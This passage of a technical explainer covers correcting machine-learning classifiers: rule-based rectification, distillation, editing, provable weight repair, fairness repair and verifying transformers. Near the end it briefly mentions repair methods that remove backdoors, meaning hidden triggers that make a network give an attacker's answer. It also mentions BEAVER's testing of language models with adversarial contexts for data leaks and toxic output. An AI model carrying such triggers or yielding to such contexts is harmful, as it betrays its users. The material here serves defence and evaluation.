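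CRIL then supposes the user knows that the tree should predict reoffending for everyone who fits this description. PyXAI adds this rule, which grows the tree from 1,079 nodes to 3,559. Removing tests that can no longer matter brings it back to 1,079, and merging identical branches reduces it to 619. The corrected tree predicts that this person will reoffend.

The new rule is probably wrong for most of the people it covers. Of the ten data records shown on CRIL's page, four match the rule, and three of those four people did not reoffend. The example is only meant to show how the software works, but it illustrates a danger of using an abductive explanation as the condition of an opposite rule. Doing so changes the prediction for every input the explanation covers, and that group can be large because the explanation contains no unnecessary features. An expert who is sure about only one person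 should use a rule that lists all of that person's features.

### Copying a boosted model into a decision tree

Rules for correcting a classifier are safer when they come from explanations of a model that the user trusts more. Audemard and colleagues use such rules in distillation, where they train a decision tree to imitate a more accurate boosted-tree model. Whenever the two models disagree on an input, a program computes an abductive explanation of the boosted model's prediction. This explanation gives a rule that holds for the boosted model on every input it covers, and the program uses the rule to rectify the decision tree. Each correction therefore reduces the number of possible inputs on which the models disagree. Rules from the same model can't conflict, so their order doesn't affect the result.

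The researchers used explanations that are quick to compute but may contain redundant features. Shorter explanations would have given more general rules, but finding them for boosted trees can take too long.

They compared this method with retraining on 13 data sets. After each disagreement, the retraining method generated up to about 100 artificial examples covered by the explanation and labelled them with the boosted model's prediction. It then removed contradictory records from the training data and learned a new tree. The next table shows median results for five of the data sets, with no limit on tree depth. "Agreement" is the share of test cases on which the tree and the boosted model predict the same class.

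| Data set | Agreement at start | After rectification | After retraining | Nodes at start | Nodes after rectification | Nodes after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 89% | 100% | 94% | 512 | 12,273 | 941 |
| Biodegradation | 85% | 100% | 91% | 183 | 76,331 | 339 |
| Breast tumour | 65% | 100% | 78% | 96 | 799 | 103 |
| Compas | 86% | 100% | 99.6% | 1,022 | 465 | 341 |
| Contraceptive | 71% | 100% | 95% | 676 | 4,543 | 559 |

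The comparison favours rectification because the test cases were also the cases that triggered the corrections. The procedure continued until no test case triggered a correction, so it was bound to reach 100%. The results do not show how often the corrected tree would agree with the boosted model on new cases. On the bank data, it took 153 corrections to eliminate the tree's 153 initial disagreements with the boosted model, so the rules fixed hardly any test cases other than those that triggered them. The rules were much more general on Compas, where 71 corrections eliminated 254 disagreements.

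After one correction, retraining had produced higher agreement than rectification on nine of the 13 data sets, including Compas, where it reached 99.6% compared with 88%. But retraining could undo earlier corrections. When the researchers limited the depth of the trees to make them more accurate, agreement after the last retraining was lower than at the start on six data sets. Retraining also took far longer. On the bank data with unlimited depth, all the retraining took more than two hours, compared with 13 seconds for the rectifications themselves.

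A tree with 76,331 nodes is not readable, so the main benefit of distillation here is faster explanations. Audemard and colleagues asked for an abductive explanation of 100 predictions per data set, with a limit of three minutes each:

| Data set | Distillation, once (s) | Tree, per explanation (s) | Boosted model, per explanation (s) | Boosted model, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 39.7 | 0.62 | 102 | 54 |
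| Biodegradation | 22.8 | 0.55 | 88 | 20 |
| Breast tumour | 0.8 | 0.004 | 78 | 19 |
| Compas | 5.0 | 0.007 | 23 | 0 |
| Contraceptive | 4.8 | 0.02 | 72 | 85 |

The averages for the boosted model exclude timeouts, and the tree had none. On every data set, distilling the model took less time than explaining a single prediction of the boosted model directly. However, as with the imitation trees that REASONX uses, the explanations are guaranteed only for the tree, whose predictions can differ from the boosted model's on inputs outside the test set.

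A tree that imitates the boosted model can still be inaccurate. On the breast tumour data, the boosted model itself was right only 53.5% of the time.

### How rectification differs from belief revision

Logicians studied how to change a set of beliefs long before anyone applied the idea to classifiers. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published postulates for belief revision, which describe how a rational agent should respond to new information. The agent accepts the information, keeps its beliefs consistent and gives up as little as possible. If the information is consistent with its existing beliefs, the agent adds it to them.

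That last principle gives the wrong result for a classifier. The loan tree's formula and the employee's rule are logically consistent, because they agree on ten of the twelve kinds of applicant. But for someone with an income of 25 and a repaid loan, the tree requires acceptance and the rule requires refusal, so joining the two with "and" implies that no such applicant exists. An agent trying to work out what the world is like could reasonably conclude this, but a bank still needs a decision when such an applicant arrives.

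*On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* compares rectification with the six postulates of a standard version of belief revision. Every rectification operator satisfies the two that require the result to be consistent and not to depend on wording. None satisfies any of the other four, including the one that requires the new information to hold afterwards. That one fails because, when Alice's rules conflict, the corrected model still has to give the customer an answer, and any answer breaks one of the rules.

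Machine-learning researchers of the 1990s worked on a similar problem called theory revision, in which they changed an expert's roughly correct rules to fit labelled examples. Rectification instead uses the expert's rules to correct a model learned from examples.

### Learning more than the expert stated

Rectification never changes an answer that the expert's rules don't cover. This makes it predictable but prevents the model from generalising from a correction. Schwind, Inoue and Marquis (2023), in *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, study edits that may also change the classifier's answers for inputs other than the new examples. The edited classifier must get the new examples right, and if the original already did, it must stay unchanged.

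In their example, a model grants loans only to people with a high income, their own home and no debts. An expert knows that two other kinds of customer should also get a loan. Both have a low income and have repaid a previous loan. One rents and has no debts, and the other owns a home and has debts. With four yes/no features, there are 16 possible profiles:

| Method | Who gets a loan | Profiles accepted |
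|---|---|---|
| Original model | high income, own home and no debts | 2 |
| Rectification | the same people and the two new profiles | 4 |
| Minimal generalisation | repaid a loan, and own home or no debts | 6 |
| Dilation | high income, own home or no debts | 14 |

Minimal generalisation pairs each new example with the most similar profile that the model already accepts and keeps only the features they share. Dilation accepts everyone who differs from an accepted profile in at most k features, with k just large enough to include the new examples. Both satisfy the postulates for editing but lead to very different lending policies. Minimal generalisation even refuses some people whom the original model accepted, namely those who meet all three of the original model's conditions but have never repaid a loan.

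Schwind and colleagues also show that a later edit can undo an earlier one. If the expert then adds a customer who should be refused and the program applies the reverse of dilation, the model again refuses the two kinds of customer from the first edit. The researchers therefore define a combined edit that takes accepted and refused examples together.

### Correcting the reasons for a prediction

Sometimes a model gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that distinguished healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones with 99% accuracy. Explanations of its predictions showed that it relied on the gel under the leaves.

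A classification rule can't make a classifier ignore an image's background. It can require a certain class for certain inputs, but ignoring the background means giving the same class to two images that show the same leaf against different backgrounds. Rectification treats each input separately, so it can't enforce a requirement that relates two inputs. For the same reason, it can't require that two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision.

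Schramowski and colleagues instead use explanatory interactive learning, in which a person marks the parts of an explanation that should not matter and the program retrains the model. To apply the correction, the program can either add copies of the image in which the marked parts vary but the label stays the same, or add a penalty during training that grows with the network's sensitivity to the marked parts.

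For the leaves, the researchers used the penalty. Accuracy on the original images fell from 99% to 95%, but the network relied less on the background. When they replaced the background with the average colour values of the training images, the uncorrected network did no better than chance, at 50%, while the corrected one reached 82%. In another test, on pictures of clothing with misleading pixels inserted, adding varied copies raised test accuracy from 48% to as much as 85%. A simulated user supplied the corrections in that test and never made a mistake or missed a misleading pixel.

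This method offers no guarantee. On ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, the corrected network still based some decisions on the background. The method also depends on explanations from tools such as LIME, which can be wrong about the model.

### When the expert is wrong

Rectification makes the classifier follow the expert's rule even if the rule is wrong. In *Rectifying Classifiers*, Marquis (2022) assumes that the expert is more reliable than the model but typically has incomplete knowledge. Editing also assumes that the new examples are correct. Retraining is less sensitive to errors, because a single wrong label may have no effect on the new model. For the same reason, a single correct label may fail to fix it.

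Before applying a rule, a user can check how often the model already follows it. The 2021 paper defines a degree of compliance, the share of possible inputs on which the model's answer agrees with T. Computing this degree is hard in general because it involves counting, but it takes polynomial time if the model and T are both in a suitable compiled form. The loan tree follows the employee's rule for ten of the twelve kinds of applicant, whereas Alice's model follows her rules in only three of eight cases. Coste-Marquis and Marquis suggest that a low degree may be a reason to clean the training data or retrain the model. It could equally mean that the expert's rules are wrong. Labelled records, such as the four matching COMPAS records, help the user tell which is the case, although an expert may have good reasons to distrust the labels too.

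Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, argue that trust in a person's feedback should depend on the situation. A developer debugging a model should be able to override it. When several experts evaluate a model, the program should weigh each expert's feedback against existing knowledge and the others' feedback. Once a model is public, existing knowledge should take priority, and users should mainly fill gaps in it.

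For the last two situations, Rago and Martinez consider weakening the requirement that the program must accept every rule. The program could accept a rule only if the rule is consistent with what is already known, or accept only part of the rule. They apply these ideas to a set of rules describing the model, which may gradually diverge from the model, and suggest using the size of this gap to decide when to retrain. They have not yet built or tested such a system.

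They also warn that accepting only part of a rule can introduce bias. Suppose an expert proposes stricter conditions for all applicants, but existing knowledge contradicts the proposal for everyone except members of one ethnic minority. A program that keeps only the consistent part would apply the stricter conditions to that minority alone.

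## Repairing the weights of a neural network

Checking an expert's rule before running a neural network works for a rule about income, but nobody can write a rule that recognises every foggy picture of a handwritten 7. Correcting a network on such inputs requires changing its weights, in the hope that the correction carries over to pictures not used in the repair. Provable repair changes the weights so that the network is guaranteed to meet a stated specification.

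### What a repair should achieve

Sotoudeh and Thakur set four aims for a repair program:

- The repaired network gives a correct output on every input in the specification.
- It also does better on similar inputs.
- It behaves as before on all other inputs.
- The program finishes quickly, even on a large network.

Researchers measure generalisation as the accuracy a repair gains on similar inputs outside the specification, and drawdown as the accuracy it loses on unrelated ones. If the specification is just a list of inputs, a lookup table of corrected answers meets every aim except generalisation, so generalisation is the main reason to change the weights.

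Developers usually correct a network by retraining or fine-tuning it. Retraining can take days or weeks. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the corrected examples alone, is much faster and doesn't need the original data, but the network may forget what it learned before. Neither method is guaranteed to correct the network, and when an attempt fails, better weights may still exist.

### Searching for new weights directly

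A verifier keeps the weights fixed and looks for one bad input. A repair program must find weights for which there is no bad input:

there are weights w′ such that, for every x in X, the network with weights w′ satisfies P.

Cohen and Strichman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, used an SMT solver to repair a network by changing only a few of its weights. The method accepts a wide range of specifications, including "either-or" conditions. However, the repair problem is a level above NP, and because the unknown weights are multiplied by unknown inputs, the solver can't rely on linear arithmetic. The method could handle networks with at most a few hundred parameters.

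In 2020, Ben Goldberger and colleagues used a neural-network verifier to find the smallest change to one layer that corrects the network's outputs on a finite list of inputs. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this method could repair an ACAS Xu network at only three points, even after running for days.

A program can also alternate between verification and training. The verifier finds a counterexample, and the program adds it to the training data with a correct output and retrains the network. If the verifier proves that the network meets the specification, the result is as certain as that of any other repair. But a specification can have infinitely many counterexamples, and training that removes one may create others, so the loop may never end.

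### Why one weight does two jobs

Changing even a single layer is NP-hard because a weight controls both the slope of a neuron's output and the boundary between linear regions. In the running example f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), suppose the second neuron has weight w, so that it computes ReLU(wx − 1). Increasing w from 1 to 2 makes the neuron's output rise twice as steeply, but also moves the point where the neuron turns on from x = 1 to x = 0.5.

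The output at a fixed input therefore doesn't change in proportion to the weight. At x = 0.75, raising w from 1 has no effect until w passes 4/3, when the neuron turns on and its output starts to rise. A solver has to consider both the on and off cases for each such neuron at each input. The last layer is an exception if no ReLU follows it, because its output is then a weighted sum and a linear program can find the best change to its weights.

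Sotoudeh and Thakur extend this to every layer by making two copies of the network. The activation copy determines which neurons are on, and the value copy uses that on/off pattern to compute the neurons' values. The copies start with the same weights, so this "decoupled" network initially behaves exactly like the original. The repair then changes the weights in one layer of the value copy. Since the on/off pattern at each input stays the same, the output depends linearly on the changes.

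### A repair at two points

Suppose f(0.5) must lie between −1 and −0.8, and f(1.5) between −0.2 and 0. The current outputs are −0.5 and −1. Let a be the change to the first neuron's weight, b the change to the second neuron's weight, and d the change to the second neuron's constant. Only the first neuron is on at x = 0.5, and both are on at x = 1.5, so

f(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

f(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + d.

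The condition at 0.5 requires a to be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, f(1.5) falls to −1.9, so b and d must raise it by at least 1.7. Raising it through the weight takes a smaller change than raising it through the constant, because the input 1.5 multiplies the weight. The smallest total change is therefore a = 0.6, b = 1.7/1.5 (about 1.133) and d = 0, which makes the outputs −0.8 and −0.2.

In an ordinary network, the same weights would fail. The second neuron would have a weight of 2.133 and turn on at about x = 0.47. At x = 0.5 it would add 0.067 to the output, giving −0.733, which is above the limit of −0.8. In the decoupled network, the neuron stays off until x = 1.

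The same method repairs deep networks and convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights across an image. It can also correct a classification, because "class c has the highest score" is a set of linear inequalities. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the value copy replaces the function with its tangent line at the activation copy's input.

If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the decoupled network can meet the specification. If there is a solution, the solver finds the smallest change in the weights. This doesn't guarantee the smallest change in the network's behaviour, so drawdown still needs to be measured.

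### A repair on a whole interval

Now suppose f(x) must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network breaks this rule at x = 1, where its output is −1. Repairing the value copy leaves the boundary between the linear regions at x = 1, and a straight line stays within limits if both its ends do. The program therefore needs to check only x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

Lowering the first neuron's weight by 0.2 is enough. The outputs at these three points become −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. If only this weight changes, no other amount works, because a smaller reduction leaves f(1) below −0.8 and a larger one raises f(0.5) above −0.4.

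The program checks x = 1 twice, once for each region, because a decoupled network's output can jump at a boundary. In the two-point repair above, the output jumps from −1.6 just below x = 1 to about −0.47 just above it. A jump like this could cause trouble in a controller that should respond smoothly.

With more inputs, the regions become polygons or higher-dimensional shapes, and the linear program checks their corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. They had also reduced regions to their corners in their 2019 work, but the SMT solver Z3 was too slow to find the new weights, so they changed one weight at a time. The linear program finds the best change to a whole layer at once.

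### Repairing an image classifier

For their largest test, Sotoudeh and Thakur used SqueezeNet, a convolutional network with about 728,000 parameters, which they restricted to nine classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs chosen because networks often misclassify them. For example, it labeled a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

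Provable repair corrected all 752, with a drawdown of 5.3 percentage points. Two fine-tuning settings did too, but with drawdowns of 13.4 and 15.4 points. The repair took eight and a half minutes, while the fine-tuning settings took more than two and a half hours and about 80 minutes, respectively.

These figures favour repair, because the researchers tried ten layers and reported the one with the lowest drawdown, measured on the same photographs they used to choose it. Trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours. Two of the layers had no solution, and a third reached the time limit. The 752 photographs had no common flaw, so the test didn't measure generalisation, and a lookup table would have corrected them with no drawdown.

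### Generalising to other foggy digits

The next test did measure generalisation. A small fully connected network classified 96.5% of clean MNIST digits correctly, but only 19.5% of foggy ones. Each part of the specification was a line between a clean image and its foggy version, and the repaired network had to classify every blend of the two correctly. With 100 lines, the specification had 16,024 key points.

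| Method | Drawdown, 10 lines | Generalisation, 10 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines | Generalisation, 100 lines | Time, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, second layer | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 656 s |
| Repair, third layer | 5.7 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, large steps | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 s |

With 100 lines, fine-tuning in small steps gained 60.0 points on new foggy digits, while the better repair gained 46.0. Fine-tuning also had a lower drawdown than that repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the advantage slight, which understates a 14-point gap. Repair generalised better with only ten lines.

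Fine-tuning was also erratic. In a run with 50 lines, the version with large steps got stuck and left the network's accuracy close to chance. A developer with spare labelled images would notice this and choose another setting. But no setting gives a guarantee for all the blends on a line, because fine-tuning uses only a sample of them.

### Repairing aircraft advisories

Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired an ACAS Xu network that broke a rule allowing only two advisories in certain situations. Their program repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space in 21 seconds. Of 5,466 violations outside those slices, the repair corrected 5,176, or 95%. The network also kept the right answer on all 5,466 unrelated test points.

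Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the unseen violations, 5,250, but introduced errors on 650 points that had been correct. It also increased the number of errors on its own training sample from 3 to 181.

The 290 remaining violations show that the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the slices. Ten flat slices have no volume in a five-dimensional space, so only a verifier could show whether the rule holds throughout it. The program used slices because listing all the linear regions of a network this size was feasible in at most two dimensions.

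A linear program also can't express the rule's "either of two advisories", so at each key point the researchers required whichever of the two had scored higher in the original network. This specification is stricter than the rule, but it guarantees the rule across a linear region only if all the region's corners require the same advisory. If they differ, a third advisory could score highest somewhere between them.

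### Keeping the original architecture

A decoupled network has two sets of weights, which adds some computation and may require changes to software built for ordinary networks. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by changing the original network directly. Its tool, APRNN, adds constraints to the linear program to fix whether each neuron is on or off at each listed input. The repair can then change the weights of one layer, as well as the constants of that layer and all later ones.

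For the two-point specification in the running example, the second neuron must be off at 0.5 and on at 1.5. The smallest total change then gives

f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.733x − 1) − 0.3.

The second neuron now turns on at about x = 0.58, so it is still off at 0.5, and the outputs are again −0.8 and −0.2. The total change is 1.03, down from 1.73 for the decoupled repair, because the constant in the output layer can now change too.

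If this linear program has no solution, repair may still be possible, because the program fixes the on/off pattern and weights with a different pattern might work.

APRNN can also repair a network over a whole region described by its corners. If all the corners have the same on/off pattern, the network is linear throughout the region, so checking the corners is enough. Tao and colleagues report that APRNN is faster than decoupled repair, generalises better, and works on large convolutional networks such as VGG19 and ResNet152. But a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which is only 32 for a five-dimensional ACAS Xu box but too many to list for a box around a 784-pixel image.

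### Bounds that depend on the weights

In 2024, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, removed the need to list corners or linear regions. Their tool, PREPARED, uses bound propagation, but with weights that are still unknown. If an input x lies between l and u, the largest possible value of wx is the larger of wl and wu. A linear program can express an upper limit v with two inequalities:

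v ≥ wl and v ≥ wu.

Lower limits work the same way, and similar inequalities bound each ReLU. The program then searches for the smallest change in the weights that makes the limits on the output satisfy the specification. It can change the weights only in the first layer it edits. In later layers it changes only the constants, because the inputs to those layers are already unknown, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the constraints nonlinear. For a large network, it can edit only the last few layers.

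Loose bounds can make the change larger than necessary. In the earlier example, f had to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and changing one weight by 0.2 was enough. With plain interval bounds, the first neuron contributes a range as wide as its weight, because x varies by 1. The allowed range is 0.4 wide, so that weight must fall from 1 to 0.4. The second neuron must also stay off, and the output must shift down by 0.2. The total change is about 1.13, more than five times what was needed.

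Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 423 properties that networks from the 2022 verification competition violated. As there was no efficient rival, they built two, each combining an earlier editing method with a verifier in a loop. Every method had ten minutes per property:

| Method | Properties enforced, of 423 |
|---|---|
| PREPARED | 423 |
| Training with a penalty for violations, plus a verifier | 185 |
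| APRNN, plus a verifier | 117 |

PREPARED needed at most 45 seconds for each. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, within an hour, PREPARED succeeded on 62 of 66 problems, the APRNN loop on 48 and the training loop on 45. These counts measure how often each method could enforce a property, but not how accurate the edited networks remained.

A repair can also limit how strongly the output responds to parts of the input. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, enforce hard limits on a network's gradients, which measure this response. The penalty that made the sugar beet network rely less on the background had a similar purpose but came with no guarantee. Tao and Thakur tested their method on convolutional image classifiers, among other networks.

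Other researchers leave the existing weights unchanged. In *Neural network editing*, Fu (2024) changes the network's function only near the fault and says this guarantees the fault's removal. REASSURE, a tool Fu helped develop, makes this change by adding a small patch network for each faulty linear region. Tao and Thakur dispute the guarantee. They describe REASSURE as unsound and incomplete, and say it needs a lot of time and memory.

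### Repairing unfair decisions

Rectification can't enforce fairness requirements, which are often "either-or". For example, if applicants differ only in sex, the network must either accept them all or refuse them all.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, handle it with a MILP solver. Let L and U be the lower and upper limits of the network's output for such a group, where an output of at least 0 means "accept". The repair needs either L ≥ 0 or U < 0. With a switch s that is 0 or 1 and a very large number M, the solver can use

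L ≥ −M(1 − s) and U < M·s.

The network must accept the whole group if s = 1 and reject it if s = 0. The solver chooses the value of s that requires the smaller change to the weights.

The tool PROF first fine-tunes the network so that it computes similar values for similar people before the last layer. A solver then changes the last layer until every group in the repair set gets a consistent answer. The fine-tuning guarantees nothing, but it leaves the solver less to correct. PROF uses linear bounds instead of plain intervals to avoid unnecessary changes.

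Ma and colleagues repaired networks trained on four data sets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. Each repair set contained 100 people, and each repair concerned sex, race or age. The table shows averages over nine repairs, together with GRFT, the strongest of the earlier methods they tested:

| | Before | GRFT | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair cases in the repair set | 9.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
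| Unfair cases in the full data set | 10.6% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Unfair cases among 100,000 random inputs | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 75.8% | 76.9% |

PROF took 18 seconds on average. Its guarantee covers only the 100 people and those similar to them, but the improvement clearly extended beyond them. Random inputs are a mild test, so Ma and colleagues also used four programs that search deliberately for unfair decisions. These found 84% to 95% fewer cases on average after the repair. The repair was much less effective for race in the income data, where one of the programs still found 74% as many cases as before.

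### How repair methods compare

Many other methods correct networks without a guarantee. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 methods on five image classifiers. They kept the data for repair separate from the test data, which some earlier evaluations had not done. The table shows the average results for each group:

| Part of the network that changes | Test errors fixed | New errors, share of test inputs | Relative change in accuracy |
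|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.8% | 1.9% | +0.17% |
| Chosen neurons | 7.3% | 1.7% | −1.01% |
| Chosen layers | 6.0% | 0.9% | −0.50% |

Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network fixed the most errors. Their averages are probably too favourable, though, because the study gives no figures for cases in which a method reduced accuracy by more than 10%, all of which involved these methods. Methods that change chosen layers were the fastest, often finishing in under a minute, and caused the fewest new errors. A method fixed more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases.

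The methods also worked less well on larger networks. Apricot, which uses networks trained on parts of the data to guide its changes, fixed more than 70% of the errors in a small digit classifier. On a larger network for photographs it fixed only 2.6%, and on the largest one it reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

These results provide little evidence about repair by linear programming, because You et al. list APRNN and decoupled repair among the existing methods but tested neither. The comparison included only two layer-level methods, REASSURE and one that uses a verifier to search for small changes. The study also measured errors on new inputs, whereas a provable repair guarantees correct answers on the inputs in its specification.

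To handle more kinds of fault, some researchers have given up guarantees. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use approximate Shapley values to find the neurons that contribute most to a fault, then try new weights for them. Their method can reduce unfairness, weaken adversarial attacks and remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. It usually reduces accuracy by less than 2%. But finding the faulty neurons requires a clean network for comparison, which someone who needs a repair may not have.

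### Choosing between repair, fine-tuning and retraining

Provable repair is most useful when a developer can state exactly what the network must do and a single violation would be serious. It also suits a developer who no longer has the training data, although measuring drawdown still requires some labelled examples. The developer should try repairing several layers, use some of the labelled examples to choose one, and measure the drawdown on the rest. The SqueezeNet results suggest starting with the later layers, where repairs reduced accuracy less.

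Fine-tuning is the better first choice for improving accuracy on a broad kind of input, such as foggy images. It needs enough examples of that kind, plus some held out for comparing settings. Retraining makes more sense when the errors come from the training data, for instance because many labels are wrong or a whole group of cases is missing. You et al. also recommend retraining methods for correcting large numbers of errors, but mainly on small networks, and recommend fine-tuning for large ones.

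A developer can also combine these methods, as PROF does, by fine-tuning first and then using a solver to enforce any parts of the specification that the network still violates. If a verifier can prove that the fine-tuned network meets the specification, the solver step is unnecessary.

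## Applying these methods to transformers and language models

The models behind chatbots are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Attention layers then let each position draw information from other positions, and ordinary layers process the result. In theory, a solver can analyze a transformer like any other neural network, but this is difficult because the transformer is large, contains attention layers and takes text as input, and because people's requirements for it are vague.

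### Why language models resist encoding

Widely used open language models have billions of parameters, while the largest competition network described earlier has 138 million. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), SMT solvers and abstract interpretation (which includes bound propagation) still work only on small networks, but recent progress suggests that checking individual properties of much larger models will become feasible.

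Attention adds a difficulty of its own. To decide how much one position should draw on another, the network multiplies numbers computed from the two tokens. In a ReLU network, a verifier only ever multiplies an unknown value by a known weight. Here both factors can be unknown, so the result is not linear even within a small region. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, a verifier can use either of two flat upper limits:

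xy ≤ x − y + 1 and xy ≤ y − x + 1.

At x = 1 and y = −1, the second limit gives the exact product, −1, but the first allows 3. At x = −1 and y = 1, the first limit is exact and the second allows 3. The smaller of two limits a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses this identity to combine the limits, then searches for good slopes as verifiers do for ordinary ReLU neurons.

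The attention layer next applies softmax, which turns the scores s₁ to s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

Raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight, so bounding the weights separately loses information. Suppose three tokens contribute the values 0, 1 and 5, and each exp(sⱼ) lies between 1 and 2. Each weight then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a lower limit of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.2 for the weighted average. The true minimum is 1.4, which occurs when the first two exponentials are 2 and the third is 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the minimum can always be reached by setting the scores of the lowest-value tokens to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits. With K tokens sorted by value, a program therefore has to try only K + 1 cases instead of 2ᴷ.

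Even if the verifier handles this step exactly, it leaves many predictions unproved because it still treats the scores as independent of one another. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested small attention models on handwritten digits. For a model that distinguishes 0 from 1 using 16 image patches, their method raised the share of correct predictions proved robust to pixel changes of up to 0.03 from 20% to 78%. For a model that recognises all ten digits, the share was only 1% for changes of the same size.

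Text input is a further problem because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. Verifiers usually consider every point within a short distance of a word's embedding, but another word is rarely that close. In a small transformer studied in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026), the smallest swap of one token for another moved the embedding about 324 times as far as the proof covered. Checking every possible text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

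The last obstacle is that there is no agreed formal definition of an "honest" or "harmless" answer, and faster solvers would not help with this. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that every evaluation therefore relies on a substitute that a program can compute, such as a search for certain strings or another model's verdict. A proof then applies only to the substitute and not to honesty or harmlessness itself.

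### The largest transformers verified so far

Liu and colleagues verified ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The deepest have six layers and 512 numbers per token, which implies about 9.4 million weights, excluding word embeddings. The same calculation gives about 4.6 million for TinyBERT, a compact language model they also tested. These seem to be among the largest transformers for which anyone has proved robustness, and are far larger than the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition.

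The proofs let one word's embedding vary and keep the other words fixed. On six-layer models, Liu and colleagues' method could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could, but on one-layer models the two performed about equally. Both methods use bounds without splitting, so neither is complete.

A program could use such proofs to run the deletion algorithm on a review, freeing one word at a time. Published explanations of this kind for transformers seem rare, and the largest networks in the explanation experiments described earlier were convolutional.

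### Bounding one model's replies to one prompt

Automated reasoning can handle much larger models when the question concerns a single prompt. A language model writes its reply one token at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many replies. BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, builds a tree of partial replies, always extends the most probable one, and runs a fixed checker on each finished reply. Suppose the finished replies that pass have a total probability of 0.70 and those that fail have 0.12. The unfinished replies have the remaining 0.18, so the model passes with a probability between 0.70 and 0.88. If the developer requires at least 0.90, the upper bound proves that the prompt is too risky.

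The team tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method that also gives valid guarantees. The team also sampled adversarial contexts placed around a request. For every task and model, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such contexts were risky.

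BEAVER can handle models with 70 billion parameters because it runs the model without reasoning about its weights. For the same reason, its proof for one prompt does not cover a rewording of that prompt. Long replies are also harder to bound, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length and much of the probability can remain in unfinished branches.

### Repairing a text classifier

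*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs transformers that classify text. Earlier provable repairs of transformers changed only the final layer, which has one row of weights per class. WARP changes the layer before it, which has 768 × 768 weights. All the attention layers come earlier and stay fixed, so the repair problem contains no softmax or products of unknowns.

The user supplies a list of misclassified texts to repair and a list of correctly classified texts to preserve. WARP then works as follows:

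1. If changes to the chosen layer would have little effect on the output, fine-tune that layer and the final one briefly.
2. Approximate the effect of a weight change on each text by a linear function.
3. Find the smallest change that keeps the correct class ahead on every text to preserve and, as far as possible, puts it ahead on every text to repair.
4. Apply the change and repeat from step 2 until the correct class leads by at least 1.0 on every text to repair.

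If the procedure finishes, every text on the repair list is classified correctly with the required lead. The guarantee for the preserved texts depends on the linear approximation, so Hsu and colleagues checked it on the repaired network. All the preserved texts kept their class, although 16 of 2,000 had a slightly smaller lead than required. For each repaired text, WARP also computes a distance within which the internal numbers entering the repaired layer can move without changing the text's class. A user cannot tell from this distance which rewordings are safe, because it does not measure changes to the words themselves.

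The researchers tested DistilBERT and BERT, which have about 66 million and 110 million parameters, on two tasks. SST-2 involves judging the sentiment of film reviews, and RTE involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "New attacks" are deliberately misleading texts that were not on the repair list. "Other texts" are ordinary ones that the network classified correctly just before the repair.

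| Task and model | Texts repaired | New attacks, original | New attacks, fine-tuning | New attacks, WARP | Other texts, fine-tuning | Other texts, WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 108 | 22% | 50% | 69% | 94% | 91% |
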